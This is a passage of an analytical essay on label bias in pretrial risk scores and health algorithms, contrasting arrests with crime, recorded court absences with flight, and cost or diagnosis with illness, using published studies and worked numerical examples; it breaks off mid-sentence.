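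Most of the racial gap came from where offenses took place. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, arrest rates for Black and White offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White offender, so the statewide gap was 20 percentage points. Detroit had the same effect on Michigan's figures, with an arrest rate of 20% compared with 43% in the rest of the state. Across states, the arrest rate for simple assault ranged from under 35% in Arkansas to 82% in Vermont.

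The Tennessee rates are close to the invented ones in the two-defendant example. If a tool gave a 20% risk of arrest for simple assault to one person in Memphis and one in Nashville, their risks of committing an assault that reached police attention would be about 77% and 37%. A national tool pools cities like these if it ignores location. This matters less within one courtroom, because a Memphis judge mostly compares Memphis defendants with each other, and differences between cities distort the level of risk the judge sees but not the ranking. The ranking is distorted by differences within a city, and police everywhere were less likely to make an arrest when the offender was a stranger to the victim.

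No single adjustment for race would let a developer correct for this in every case. Fogliato and colleagues fitted a standard regression that predicted arrest from race, age, injury, weapons, location and other details of the incident. With those details held fixed, White offenders had about 27% higher odds of arrest for robbery and 3% to 4% higher odds for assault, with no clear difference for rape or murder. The race effect changed when the researchers refitted the model on different parts of the data. White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested when the victim was White, but when the victim was Black the association was weaker, and for rape and simple assault it reversed.

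The figures cover only crimes that police recorded. An agency that leaves out incidents without an arrest would appear to have an excellent detection rate, so some of the gap between Arkansas and Vermont may come from differences in recording practices. The researchers also could not identify wrongful arrests, so they had no estimate of f. Arrest rates were low where more offenders are Black, and the researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, but their data could not separate these explanations.

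### The dispute over violent arrests

Other researchers think arrests for violence are good enough for judging whether a tool is racially biased. Skeem and Lowenkamp, whom Fogliato and colleagues quote, called them "the most unbiased criterion" available. The evidence includes victim surveys, in which the racial mix of the violent offenders victims describe roughly matches that of the people police arrest. Earlier studies of police records also found that Black violent offenders were, if anything, less likely to be arrested.

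Fogliato and colleagues accept this evidence about averages but argue that it does not show that arrest is equally likely for every offense. In an invented example, half of one group's offenders live where police make an arrest 60% of the time, and the other half live where the rate is 20%. The other group's offenders all live where the rate is 40%. Both groups average 40%, so a comparison by race finds no bias. But a score that predicts arrest still understates the crime risk of people in the 20% area by a factor of three relative to people in the 60% area.

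The two sides are largely answering different questions. The evidence favors Skeem and Lowenkamp on whether violent arrests exaggerate the average difference in offending between Black and White Americans. The low arrest rates for Black offenders in police records may be compatible with the close match in victim surveys, because Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that crimes against Black victims are more likely to reach the police, and more reporting could offset fewer arrests per report. But a judge compares individuals, and Fogliato and colleagues have the stronger argument for that purpose. Even the least biased measure available can be wrong by a factor of two between neighboring cities.

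Mayson explains that if arrest rates differ because enforcement differs, the remedy is to correct the data or stop using them, but if they differ because offending differs, no change to the data or the algorithm will remove the disparity without making the predictions worse. Drug arrests are a fairly clear case of distorted enforcement, since Black and White Americans use marijuana at similar rates but police have arrested Black users far more often. Arrests for violent crimes seem less distorted by race but heavily distorted by place and type of offense.

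### Simulating undetected crime

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much undetected crime biases real risk assessment tools. They sampled 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas, and calculated four risk scores for each: two from the PSA, one from a Virginia pretrial tool and one from a British reconviction scale. They then matched Black and White people of the same sex and similar age and arrest history, and compared their scores.

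Next they added crimes that police had missed. For each type of crime and each demographic group, they divided the number of arrests by an estimated arrest rate, which is the equation above with f = 0. A group with 100 arrests and an arrest rate of 20% would have committed 500 crimes, 400 of them undetected. Arrest rates for drug offenses and drunk driving came from a national survey in which people report their own behavior, and rates for violence and property crime came from the victim survey. They distributed the undetected crimes at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests for the same offense. Then they matched people again, this time on both arrests and simulated crimes.

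The table shows how much higher Black people scored than matched White people, as a percentage of each tool's range.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on arrests and simulated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| British reconviction scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |

On the PSA's six-point scale for any new arrest, the larger gap is about a third of a point. That is modest for one person, but more than six times the gap an arrest-only comparison would show.

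The PSA rows are directly relevant to whether trust in outputs should depend on how observable their targets are, because they compare two scores from one system for the same people. The score for violent arrests has the smaller gap. Zilka and colleagues think the general score does worse because it is sensitive to drug offenses and drunk driving, for which Black men are more likely than White men to be arrested. They could not calculate the failure-to-appear score from their data, so the comparison leaves out the PSA's best-observed target.

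The direction of the simulation's result was almost certain in advance, because if White offenders escape arrest more often for common offenses, as the surveys show, matching on total crime is bound to widen the gap. The simulation adds an estimate of the gap's size. The figures in the table assume that people with an arrest record committed all the undetected crimes. When the researchers estimated that share instead, the gaps were slightly smaller, and other reasonable settings changed them little. Results for Hispanic people varied too much to be reliable. The simulation's largest weakness is that it uses national arrest rates instead of Harris County's, even though Fogliato and colleagues had found that rates vary greatly from place to place.

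The simulation also concerns past crimes rather than label error. It shows that people with similar criminal histories can get different scores because police detected more of one person's crimes, but not how often either person will offend in the future. Arrests enter a tool like the PSA twice, first in the record used to calculate the score and then in the outcome the score predicts, which is the label.

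### Predicting arrest for its own sake

A tool's defender could answer that it openly predicts arrest and should be judged on how well it does that. This is a complete defense for a user like the jail administrator who forecasts bookings, since s = 1 and f = 0 by definition. Arrest also matters in itself to the person arrested, who may lose a job over it.

The defense fails if the user then treats the score as a measure of danger. Mayson and the Partnership on AI both reject "any arrest" as a substitute for serious crime. Fogliato and colleagues recommend tools that either correct for differences in detection or target one specific type of crime, as some existing tools do for violence between partners. Zilka and colleagues suggest giving less weight to arrests for offenses such as drug possession, where detection probably varies most between groups.

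A judge who has only an arrest score can still draw some conclusions about crime. If wrongful arrests are rare, the score gives a minimum crime risk. With f at 2%, an arrest risk of 20% implies a crime risk of at least 18%, even if police catch every offender. The judge can also compare two defendants when their scores differ by a larger factor than their detection rates plausibly could. A defendant who scores 30% is more likely to offend than one who scores 15%, unless police are more than twice as likely to catch the first. A twofold difference in detection may be unlikely within one city and one type of offense, but Fogliato and colleagues found a difference of about that size between Memphis and Nashville.

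Low scores support much weaker conclusions, because when detection is poor, the equation puts no useful upper limit on the probability that a defendant commits a crime. Police clear roughly 5% of property crimes, so a defendant with a 4% risk of arrest for theft could have an 80% chance of stealing something while on release.

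## How directly court appearance is observed

A missed hearing is less likely than a crime to go unnoticed, because it happens in front of a judge and a clerk. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, a validation of the PSA in New Mexico, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) compared the state courts' database with their own case-by-case lookups in two judicial districts. The two sources agreed on missed court dates in 99% of cases, on new criminal activity in 92.7% and on new violent activity in 95.7%. The last figure is weaker than it looks, because only about 6% of defendants had a new violent case, so two unrelated records would agree about 89% of the time. For a judge who wants to know whether someone will miss a hearing, the label is nearly as good as it could be, but bail law often concerns a different question.

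### Missed dates and flight

Under the federal Bail Reform Act of 1984, a judge may set conditions of release that will "reasonably assure the appearance" of the defendant, a standard that covers any missed hearing. But the court may hold a detention hearing over concerns about appearance only if there is a serious risk that the defendant will flee.

*Court Nonappearance and New Case Filings* (Kennedy, Blair and Wosje, 2022), a paper for the National Institute of Corrections, describes three kinds of missed court date distinguished by the legal scholar Lauryn Gouldin. Some defendants flee the jurisdiction. Local absconders stay but actively and persistently avoid court. The third kind, low-cost nonappearance, includes people who forgot the date, had no ride or childcare, or skipped a hearing to keep a job. A phone call will often bring them back. The PSA's failure-to-appear score treats all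 three kinds the same.

Among felony defendants released in large urban counties in 2009, 17% missed at least one hearing, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Most of them returned within a year, and only 3% of everyone released was still missing after that. Kennedy and colleagues give the 3% as a share of those who missed court, but the correct figure for that group is about 18%. Even that figure measures flight only roughly, since some of the missing probably never left town and some who fled were caught within the year.

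The equation that linked arrests to crimes also applies here if c is the probability of flight and a is the probability of a recorded missed date. Someone who has fled will almost certainly miss the next hearing, so s is close to 1. But f, the probability that someone who does not flee misses court, is (0.17 − 0.03)/0.97, or about 14%. Many people recorded as missing court therefore never fled, which is a different error from the one in arrest records, where many people who committed crimes are left out.

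This error is unlikely to be random. Two defendants might each have a 3% chance of fleeing. One owns a car and misses hearings for ordinary reasons 5% of the time, while the other depends on a bus and an inflexible employer and misses them 30% of the time. Their total chances of a recorded missed date are about 8% and 32%. The PSA does not use car ownership or employment as inputs, but earlier missed dates account for up to five of the seven points on its failure-to-appear scale, so the second defendant's transport problems will probably raise their score. Fleeing also takes money, so the defendant with the lower score may be better able to flee.

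In the 2009 data, 5% of released murder defendants missed court, compared with 28% of those charged with motor vehicle theft. A New York study of cases from 2022, which APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024* summarizes, found the lowest rate of missed court dates among people charged with violent felonies, 10 percentage points below the rate for misdemeanors. People facing long sentences have the most reason to run, so missed dates again seem to reflect mostly something other than flight. Selective labels may explain part of the pattern, because judges release few murder defendants and presumably choose them with care.

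### How courts record an absence

Suppose a man misses court on Monday because his bus breaks down, and he comes in on Tuesday. Whether he has a failure to appear on his record depends on where he lives. According to Kennedy and colleagues, most systems count the warrants that judges issue. Some judges issue one immediately, while others wait until the end of the day or allow a grace period. Michigan has presumed a 48-hour grace period for many first-time absences since 2020. In Harris County, Texas, a consent decree for misdemeanor cases counts an absence only if the court issued a warrant that either led to an arrest or stayed open for 30 days.

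Courts and researchers also differ in whether they count hearings or people. *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10% to 15% of court dates for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, ended in a warrant for nonappearance. Nearly a third of clients received at least one such warrant during 2022. The two figures are compatible, because someone with a 12% chance of missing each date has a 32% chance of missing at least one of three, if the chances are independent. The PSA's label records whether a person missed any hearing in the case. By the same arithmetic, a court that needs two hearings to finish a case would record a failure for 23% of people with that 12% chance, and a court that needs six would record one for 54%.

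The number of hearings in a case depends partly on whether people other than the defendant turn up. Graef, Mayson and colleagues (2024), in *Systemic Failure to Appear in Court*, studied ten years of cases in Philadelphia. An essential witness or private attorney missed at least one hearing in 53% of cases, while defendants did so in 19%. The 53% pools several people per case, but police officers (31%) and victims (47%) each missed hearings in more cases than defendants did, according to *Showing Up for Court*, APPR's interview with two of the researchers. When a witness is absent, prosecutors may ask for a postponement, which gives the defendant another date to miss, or drop the case, which leaves the defendant with no more hearings to attend.

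The Philadelphia courts had no system for tracking these other absences, even though they took place in the same rooms, so the researchers had to work from clerks' notes. An easily observed event can still leave no usable label if nobody has the job of recording it.

Lake County, Illinois, has replaced the term "failure to appear" with "recorded court absence", partly because it wanted more neutral language, according to Safety and Justice Challenge's *Getting to Court as Scheduled* (2023). Like "new criminal arrest", the new term describes the label accurately and leaves the judge to work out what it implies.

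Courts could also record something closer to flight. A Michigan task force proposed reserving "abscondence" for people who miss court with the intent to avoid or delay their case, but a clerk cannot see intent. Kennedy and colleagues suggest the more practical test of whether the person tries to resolve the absence within a set time by contacting the court, a lawyer or a supervising agency.

A stricter label, such as still being missing after a year, would again depend on detection rates. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that police rarely go looking for people with these warrants and typically arrest them at the next unrelated encounter, such as a traffic stop. People whom police often stop would therefore look less like fugitives than people they rarely stop.

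### What reminders change

Several experiments have tested whether clearer communication from courts reduces missed dates. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, studied summonses for minor offenses in New York City, such as drinking from an open container. The old form gave the court date near the bottom and warned of an arrest warrant only on the back. A redesigned form moved the date and place to the top and the warning to the front. The researchers compared people who received one of an officer's last old forms with people who received one of the same officer's first new ones, rather than assigning the forms at random. They estimated that the redesign cut missed dates from 47% to 40.8%.

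Their second study was a randomized trial among 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number. Without text messages, 37.9% missed court. Among people sent three messages in the week before the hearing, 29.9% missed it. The most effective wording cut the rate by 9.9 percentage points. Some messages warned of arrest, which may have changed the minds of people who had planned to stay away. But messages that only helped people plan, without mentioning a penalty, still cut the rate by 6 points. Few of the people who came to court because of a text message can have been fugitives.

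Chohlas-Wood and colleagues ran a similar trial with 5,709 public defender clients, some charged with felonies. Reminders reduced the share of clients with a warrant issued at their next court date from 12.1% to 9.7%, and the share jailed for missing court from 6.6% to 5.2%. The effects were similar for felonies and misdemeanors. Earlier trials had mixed results. Emanuel and Ho found a 39% reduction from a base rate of 21%, while a trial with 946 defendants found slightly more warrants among people who got reminders, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

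A model trained on the New Yorkers who got no messages would predict a 37.9% risk of missing court for the average person in the trial, which is 8 percentage points too high once the court starts sending reminders. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn that many existing pretrial tools may overestimate risk for this reason. If reminders reduced everyone's risk by the same proportion, the ranking of people by risk would stay the same, but in New York they seem to have helped some people more than others. In an exploratory analysis, missed dates fell by 12.5 percentage points among people from the poorest fifth of neighborhoods and by 6.4 points among the rest. Reminders may therefore change how people rank by risk, and a score developed before they began would not reflect that change.

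Remote hearings may matter even more. Kennedy and colleagues report that missed appearances fell from 20% to less than 1% in New Jersey after courts began holding hearings by video, and from 13.6% to 4.4% in El Paso, Texas, between January 2019 and April 2021. These before-and-after comparisons span the start of the pandemic, when much else changed, so video probably does not account for all of the decline.

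The failure-to-appear score therefore partly measures how a court operates. A person who forgot a hearing did miss it, so the label isn't wrong. But the question "would this person miss a hearing if released?" is incomplete unless it specifies what the court will do to help the person attend.

### Predicting the record and interpreting it

A score's *accuracy* is how well it predicts the recorded label, and the label's *validity* is how well it represents the target. Validation studies of the PSA measure accuracy. Severson and colleagues analyzed 10,872 felony cases from the two New Mexico districts and found that both six-point scales ranked people in the right order.

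| PSA score | Appeared at all hearings | No new arrest or charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 83.2% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 72.8% | 79.7% |
| 4 | 63.3% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| 6 | 48.5% | 59.6% |

Each column uses its own scale, so a person can be in the first row for appearance and the fourth for arrest. Among people without the violence flag, 95.3% had no new violent arrest or charge, compared with 87.3% of those with the flag.

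Severson and colleagues began with 53,268 cases and dropped most of them, largely because jail records were unreliable. They say they excluded people who stayed in custody throughout, but their table lists only 83.4% of the sample as released. If the others were in jail and counted as successes, the success rates in the table are too high, probably most of all for people with the highest scores.

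Each scale's AUC is how often the scale ranks a person who had the outcome above one who did not, counting ties as half. Severson and colleagues also cite an earlier validation in Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque.

| Validation | Failure to appear | Any new arrest or charge | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two New Mexico districts, 2025 | 0.713 | 0.678 | 0.584 |
| Bernalillo County, 2021 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

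A Kentucky study found values between 0.67 and 0.70. In both New Mexico validations, the score with the best-observed label did at least as well as the others, but in Harris County it did worst. Evidently, a tool's accuracy in predicting an outcome does not depend only on how well a court can observe it.

The violence flag's low AUC values partly reflect its yes-or-no format. The New Mexico rates imply that the flag was on for about 28% of people who later had a violent arrest or charge and 12% of everyone else. The AUC compares pairs of people, one from each group. In about two-thirds of these pairs, both people have the same flag value, so the pair counts as half right. A six-point scale produces fewer ties. Severson and colleagues also blame the rarity of violent cases and the difficulty of predicting them. None of this is evidence about whether police detect violence reliably.

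AUC also does not measure the overall level of risk. The failure-to-appear scale had similar AUCs in the two New Mexico districts (0.704 and 0.700), although 65.0% of defendants appeared at all their hearings in one and 78.9% in the other. Differences between the defendants or between the courts may explain the gap in appearance rates, and the study did not adjust for them.

High accuracy in predicting missed court dates would not show that the score predicts flight. In New Mexico, 10% of people with the lowest score missed court, compared with 51.5% of people with the highest score. Suppose that 3% of people at every score fled. Ordinary absences would then range from 7% to 48.5%, and the table would look the same, but the score would be useless for predicting flight, with an AUC of 0.5. The true AUC for flight could be higher or lower, and is unknown because the validation did not measure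 flight. Similarly, high accuracy in predicting arrests would not show that the arrest scale predicts crime.

How directly a record of missed court dates measures the target depends on the decision being made. The label and the target are the same for a clerk planning next month's hearings, and nearly the same for a judge deciding whether to order reminders, provided that the score comes from a court that works in a similar way. But for a judge deciding whether to jail someone as a flight risk, the record is a poor proxy. By the 2009 figures, someone who misses a date has roughly an 18% chance of still being missing a year later, whereas someone arrested for violence very likely committed an offense, if wrongful arrests are rare. The comparison reverses for clean records, because someone who has attended every hearing has almost certainly not fled, while someone with no arrests may have committed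 a crime. Observability depends on both the label and the target, so the PSA's three scores can't be ranked by it until the judge specifies a target for each.

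## Comparing a proxy with the true outcome

When data include both a proxy and the target, researchers can train a model on the proxy and then count its mistakes on the target. A hospital's files can show both what a patient's care cost and how ill the patient was, and a blood test can detect diabetes that no doctor has diagnosed. Bail records do not show who fled or who committed a crime that police missed, so nobody can calculate how far a pretrial score is from either target.

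### Health care costs and illness

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examines a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give extra help to people with complex medical needs. The target is how much care a patient needs, but the label is how much the patient's care costs. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualify automatically, according to an account of the study in Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Those from the 55th to the 96th percentile may qualify, depending on what their doctor thinks.

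The researchers had both the insurance claims used to generate the scores and clinical records for the same people. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large health system, according to a summary by NIHCM, a health policy foundation. They compared the two groups' chronic conditions and laboratory results at each risk level. At the 97th percentile of predicted risk, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

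Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the tool predicted its label about equally well for both groups, and a test against that label would not have found this problem. But Black patients were less likely to receive treatment, and therefore cost less than equally ill white patients. Spending per illness has the same role here as the detection rate in the arrest equation. Obermeyer and colleagues found a tool in use that, like the one Lum and Shah invented, passes every test on its label while misjudging one group.

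Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. The researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias. To get this figure, they simulated replacing white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. A simple count of who enrolled might have suggested that the tool favored Black patients, since they were only 12% of the sample.

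Chicago Booth reports that the tool's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. By one measure, this reduced the bias by 86%. The developers had reason to choose costs, which rise strongly with illness, but a proxy can track its target closely across a whole population and still be biased for one group.

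Giving the model each patient's race can make the problem worse. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, tried this on an artificial dataset of 48,784 patient-years that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate the original. Once the model could use race, Black and white patients at the 55th percentile had equal costs, but the gap in chronic conditions grew. In the data, Black patients cost less than white patients with similar files, so including race lowered the scores of people the model was already underrating. A developer who checked fairness against costs would have counted this as an improvement.

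The count of chronic conditions is itself a label. Mhasawade and colleagues assume that it is unbiased, but a condition usually enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often, the records probably miss more of their illnesses, and the true gap is wider than 26%.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model every available feature can do harm when the label is a proxy. Developers often do this because they assume a useless feature is harmless.

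Their main example concerns policing. Suppose two men each have three past arrests, and police detect 60% of crimes where the first man lives and 30% where the second lives. The first man has probably committed about five crimes and the second about ten. Past behavior only partly predicts future behavior, so suppose the first goes on to commit six more crimes and the second eight. Police will then arrest the first man 3.6 times on average and the second 2.4 times. (The numbers are invented.) A model that knows where the men live will correctly predict more arrests for the first man. A judge who reads its score as a measure of crime will wrongly conclude that the first man is more dangerous.

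The theorem compares a small model, which predicts the label Y from features X, with a full model that also uses a feature Z. It measures each model's error as the average squared difference between its prediction and the target Y*. In the notation used here, the result is

error of full model − error of small model = G − 2C.

G is the amount by which adding Z reduces the error in predicting the *label*. C is the average covariance between the full model's prediction and the target among people with the same X. C is positive if people with higher predictions tend to have higher target values, and negative if they tend to have lower ones.

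The proof starts by expanding the square. A model's error is the average of its squared predictions, minus twice the average product of prediction and target, plus a term that is the same for both models. Adding Z raises the average squared prediction by G, because it spreads the predictions out, and raises the average product by C.

If the label is the target, C equals G and the difference is −G, so the new feature helps as much as a test on the label indicates. The same is true if the label differs from the target only by random noise unrelated to the features. With systematic label error, C can be smaller than G or even negative. The full model is worse whenever G is more than twice C.

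Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler condition for cases in which the prediction is linear in Z. Dropping Z improves predictions of the target if, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the target, or the reverse. More broadly, the theorem implies that if Z rises with the label in these cases, a developer should drop Z when its covariance with the label is more than twice its covariance with the target.

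The researchers illustrate the theorem with an artificial population in which a person's arrests depend on their crimes and on how heavily police patrol the neighborhood. Four numbers describe this population:

- α is the direct effect of neighborhood on arrests.
- β is the effect of neighborhood on crime.
- γ is the effect of crime on arrests.
- δ measures how far a person's past and future crime go together for reasons other than neighborhood.

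They set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and vary β. When β is zero, meaning that neighborhood has no effect on crime, their equations give the following average squared errors.

| Prediction based on | Error for future arrests | Error for future crime |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighborhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| Nothing (the average for everyone) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding neighborhood makes the model clearly better at predicting arrests, but worse at predicting crime than giving everyone the same score. With these settings, neighborhood has opposite correlations with arrests and crime only while β is below about 0.09, but the small model predicts crime better until β reaches about 0.38. A developer may therefore be right to leave out a feature that predicts crime if it predicts arrests much more strongly.

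### Simulated crimes and real arrests

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues next analyzed 25,918 felony cases with Black or non-Hispanic white defendants from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict rearrest. The small model used age and the number of past arrests. The full model also used whether the arrest took place in a "high-policing" area, meaning a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests.

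The arrests were real, but the researchers had to simulate the crimes. They assumed that each person's probability of committing another offense was

logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ),

where logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability, and Z is 1 in a high-policing area and 0 elsewhere. The number ρ sets how much more or less often people in those areas offend, compared with others of the same age and arrest record. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending if the arrest took place outside a high-policing area. Inside one, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1.

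The small model was better at predicting the simulated crimes when ρ was negative, and the full model was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. Nobody knows the real value of ρ, and assumptions about it cannot be tested with arrest data. The example of the two men suggests that ρ is negative, because people in heavily policed areas need to commit fewer crimes to build a given record. But a district can also have many arrests because it has a lot of crime, which would push ρ up. A developer who keeps whichever model predicts rearrest better is in effect assuming that ρ is not negative.

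The PSA avoids this error by not using a defendant's neighborhood, but it does use past convictions, and these also depend on which crimes police detect.

### Choosing patients with fewer features

In their last test, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the artificial health data from Obermeyer's study, which includes illness records, so they did not need to simulate the target. They trained two models to predict future medical costs. The full model used 150 predictors, including demographics and past costs, and the small model used only the 128 that described current health. For each model, the researchers filled a hypothetical care program with the highest-scoring patients and counted how many had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

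The small model enrolled more of these high-need patients at every program size. It also enrolled more Black patients, even though it had no information about race. The full model's welfare loss is the number of very sick people who lose a place to healthier but more expensive patients. The researchers plot this loss for programs of up to about 20,000 places and do not summarize it as a single number.

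The comparison somewhat favors the small model, which sees only current health, because many of next year's chronic diseases are ones patients already have. The researchers also removed past costs and demographics together, so the result does not show how much harm each one did. Mhasawade and colleagues' experiment suggests that including race was harmful. Among patients with similar files, being Black was correlated with lower costs but more illness, and a feature does harm when its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome are opposite.

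Dropping features is a limited remedy because it requires the developer to know roughly how a feature relates to the target, and it doesn't fix the label's errors. A developer who knows more can try to correct those errors directly.

### Undiagnosed diabetes

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) compares a proxy with the true outcome for a model that predicts who has diabetes. Such a model is used to decide whom to test, and developers might train it on survey answers about whether a doctor has diagnosed the disease. But a public health study cited in the paper estimated that 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. A model trained on diagnoses will therefore underestimate everyone's risk, especially that of uninsured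 people.

Their solution is a *measurement model*, which describes how the target produces the label. It gives each person an unobserved severity score. People who score above zero have diabetes, but they are diagnosed only if they score above a second, higher threshold. That second threshold is higher for people without insurance, who presumably need worse symptoms before they see a doctor.

The researchers could not find the thresholds from diagnosis data alone, so they calculated them from the published estimates. Starting from an overall diabetes rate of 14%, they found that a threshold of about 0.21 would leave 16% of cases undiagnosed among insured people, and one of about 0.38 would leave 29% undiagnosed among uninsured people. If 14% of both groups have diabetes, these thresholds imply that about 12% of insured people and 10% of uninsured people have a diagnosis. An ordinary model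 with insurance status as an input would treat this difference as a difference in health.

The researchers tested the correction on a national health survey that measures participants' blood sugar, so it also finds undiagnosed cases. They compared four models.

| | Trained on diagnoses, without insurance status | Trained on diagnoses, with insurance status | Measurement model | Trained on true disease status |
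|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (closer to zero is better) | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.324 | −0.324 |
| Correct classifications | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| People classified as diabetic who had diabetes | 57.4% | 57.3% | 58.5% | 58.9% |

The log score is better when a model gives higher probabilities to what turns out to be true. On every measure, the corrected model did about as well as the one trained on people's true disease status, although it learned only from diagnoses and the published estimates. The differences look small partly because only 14% of people have diabetes, so a model that predicted no one had it would be right 86% of the time. The correction matters more for the predicted risks. The corrected model's predictions closely matched the true rates for both insured and uninsured people, while the ordinary models' predictions were too low.

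### When outside knowledge is weak

Mikhaeil and colleagues also tried a measurement model on the artificial population of arrests and crimes. It predicted crime better than both models that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared, and nearly as well as a model trained on the crimes themselves. Its errors were also unrelated to neighborhood. But the researchers gave it initial assumptions close to the true values of β and γ, which a real developer would not know.

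Arrest data cannot supply those values. They show the total link between neighborhood and arrests, α + βγ, but not how much of it comes from policing (α) and how much from crime (βγ). If the total is 0.4, α could be 0.4, with no difference in crime between neighborhoods. Or α could be 0.2, with β at 0.5 and γ at 0.4, so that neighborhoods differ a great deal in crime. Both cases can produce the same arrest records, so collecting more records would not distinguish them. Lum and Shah had the same difficulty with drug arrests in Manhattan.

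When the researchers deliberately gave the measurement model wrong values for β or γ, it predicted crime less accurately. Getting β right mattered most for avoiding predictions that were systematically too high or too low in some neighborhoods. A correction based on poor knowledge can therefore leave a bias in place or add a new one, while giving users the impression that the problem is solved.

A measurement model has two advantages over ordinary regression. A developer can enter a wide range of possible values for an assumption instead of a single guess, and the predictions will become correspondingly less certain. The developer can also change one assumption at a time to see which predictions depend on it. An ordinary model trained on arrests also relies on an assumption, that label error is unrelated to the features, but nothing in its output shows this. Mikhaeil and colleagues conclude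 that assumptions about crime will always skew predictions of crime based on arrests.

Adjusting for differences in detection may also violate equal protection law, because it can require the model to treat people differently by race.

### Audited samples

The third premise of the argument for weighting by observability is that label error is harder to gauge when the target is harder to observe. This has exceptions where a second source of data exists, as with diabetes. Diagnoses miss between one in six and almost one in three cases, but other researchers had tested a sample of the population and measured what the diagnoses missed. Predictions corrected using that measurement were as good as ones based on true disease status. The premise should therefore be about the best available evidence on the target, which may come from a much smaller dataset than the one used to train the model.

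Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend deliberately collecting such evidence. If measuring the target for everyone would cost too much, developers can measure it for a subset, much as AI developers can mix costly and cheap evaluations of a model's output. The subset may be too small to train a model on, but developers can still use it to learn which features improve predictions of the target and to estimate the error rates that a measurement model requires.

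An audit of this kind can be fairly small. Suppose a health system wants to know what share of its uninsured patients with diabetes are undiagnosed, give or take 6 percentage points. If the true share is 29%, it needs to find about 220 people with diabetes. At a diabetes rate of 14%, that means sampling about 1,600 uninsured patients and testing those without a diagnosis. Rarer conditions require much larger samples. If only 1% of patients had the disease, the same precision would take a sample of about 22,000.

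The sample has to be random, or at least random within known groups. If only volunteers took part, the audit would have selective labels too. The audit also has to cover the differences that matter. One that compared arrest rates only by race would have missed the gap between Memphis and Nashville. The results go out of date when detection changes, as it did when Baltimore police began solving more robberies.

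The audit must also measure the target, or something whose errors differ from the label's. Mhasawade and colleagues note that their method can identify a biased proxy only if at least one unbiased proxy is available. Checking costs against chronic conditions worked because the two records have at least partly different errors. Checking arrests against convictions would reveal much less, since a crime that never leads to an arrest seldom leads to a conviction.

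A court could audit flight by drawing 300 missed hearings at random and having staff find out what happened to each person. If 18% had fled, the estimate would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. The staff could also check whether the people who fled had higher failure-to-appear scores than those who missed court for reasons such as a missed bus. A judge would learn far more about flight from this audit than from another validation against recorded absences.

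Crime is much harder to audit than flight. Victim surveys can count thefts that police never heard about, but victims usually cannot say which released defendant committed them. Surveys that ask people about their own offenses depend on honest answers, which a defendant awaiting trial has good reason not to give. A judge therefore has a better chance of learning how badly the failure-to-appear score measures flight than how badly the arrest score measures crime, even though both are poor proxies.

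## How much less weight a poorly observed target should get

A judge who knows that an arrest score measures crime badly still has to decide what to do with it. "Giving it less weight" can mean at least five things:

- *Moving the score toward the base rate*, which is the average for everyone. If the average risk is 20%, a score of 60% might become 40%.
- *Giving it a smaller coefficient in a combined score.* A county might count one point on the arrest scale as half a point on the scale for missed court dates. The PSA's conditions of use forbid merging the scores, but a county's table of release conditions can have much the same effect.
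- *Reporting a wider interval*, such as 30% to 90% instead of 50% to 70%.
- *Requiring a higher score before acting*, for example ordering supervision at a score of 5 instead of 4.
- *Not using the score.*

Different ways of giving a score less weight can conflict. Moving every score halfway to a 20% base rate lowers a 60% risk to 40%, but it also raises a 5% risk to 12.5%, so a low-risk defendant looks more dangerous. A higher threshold can only reduce the number of people the court restricts. A wider interval changes no decision unless the court has a rule for using it.

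### Random errors in the label

The simplest rule would be to give a prediction less weight the noisier its label is. This fails when the noise is random. Suppose the label is the target plus an error, Y = Y* + e, and the error averages zero among people with any given features. Then

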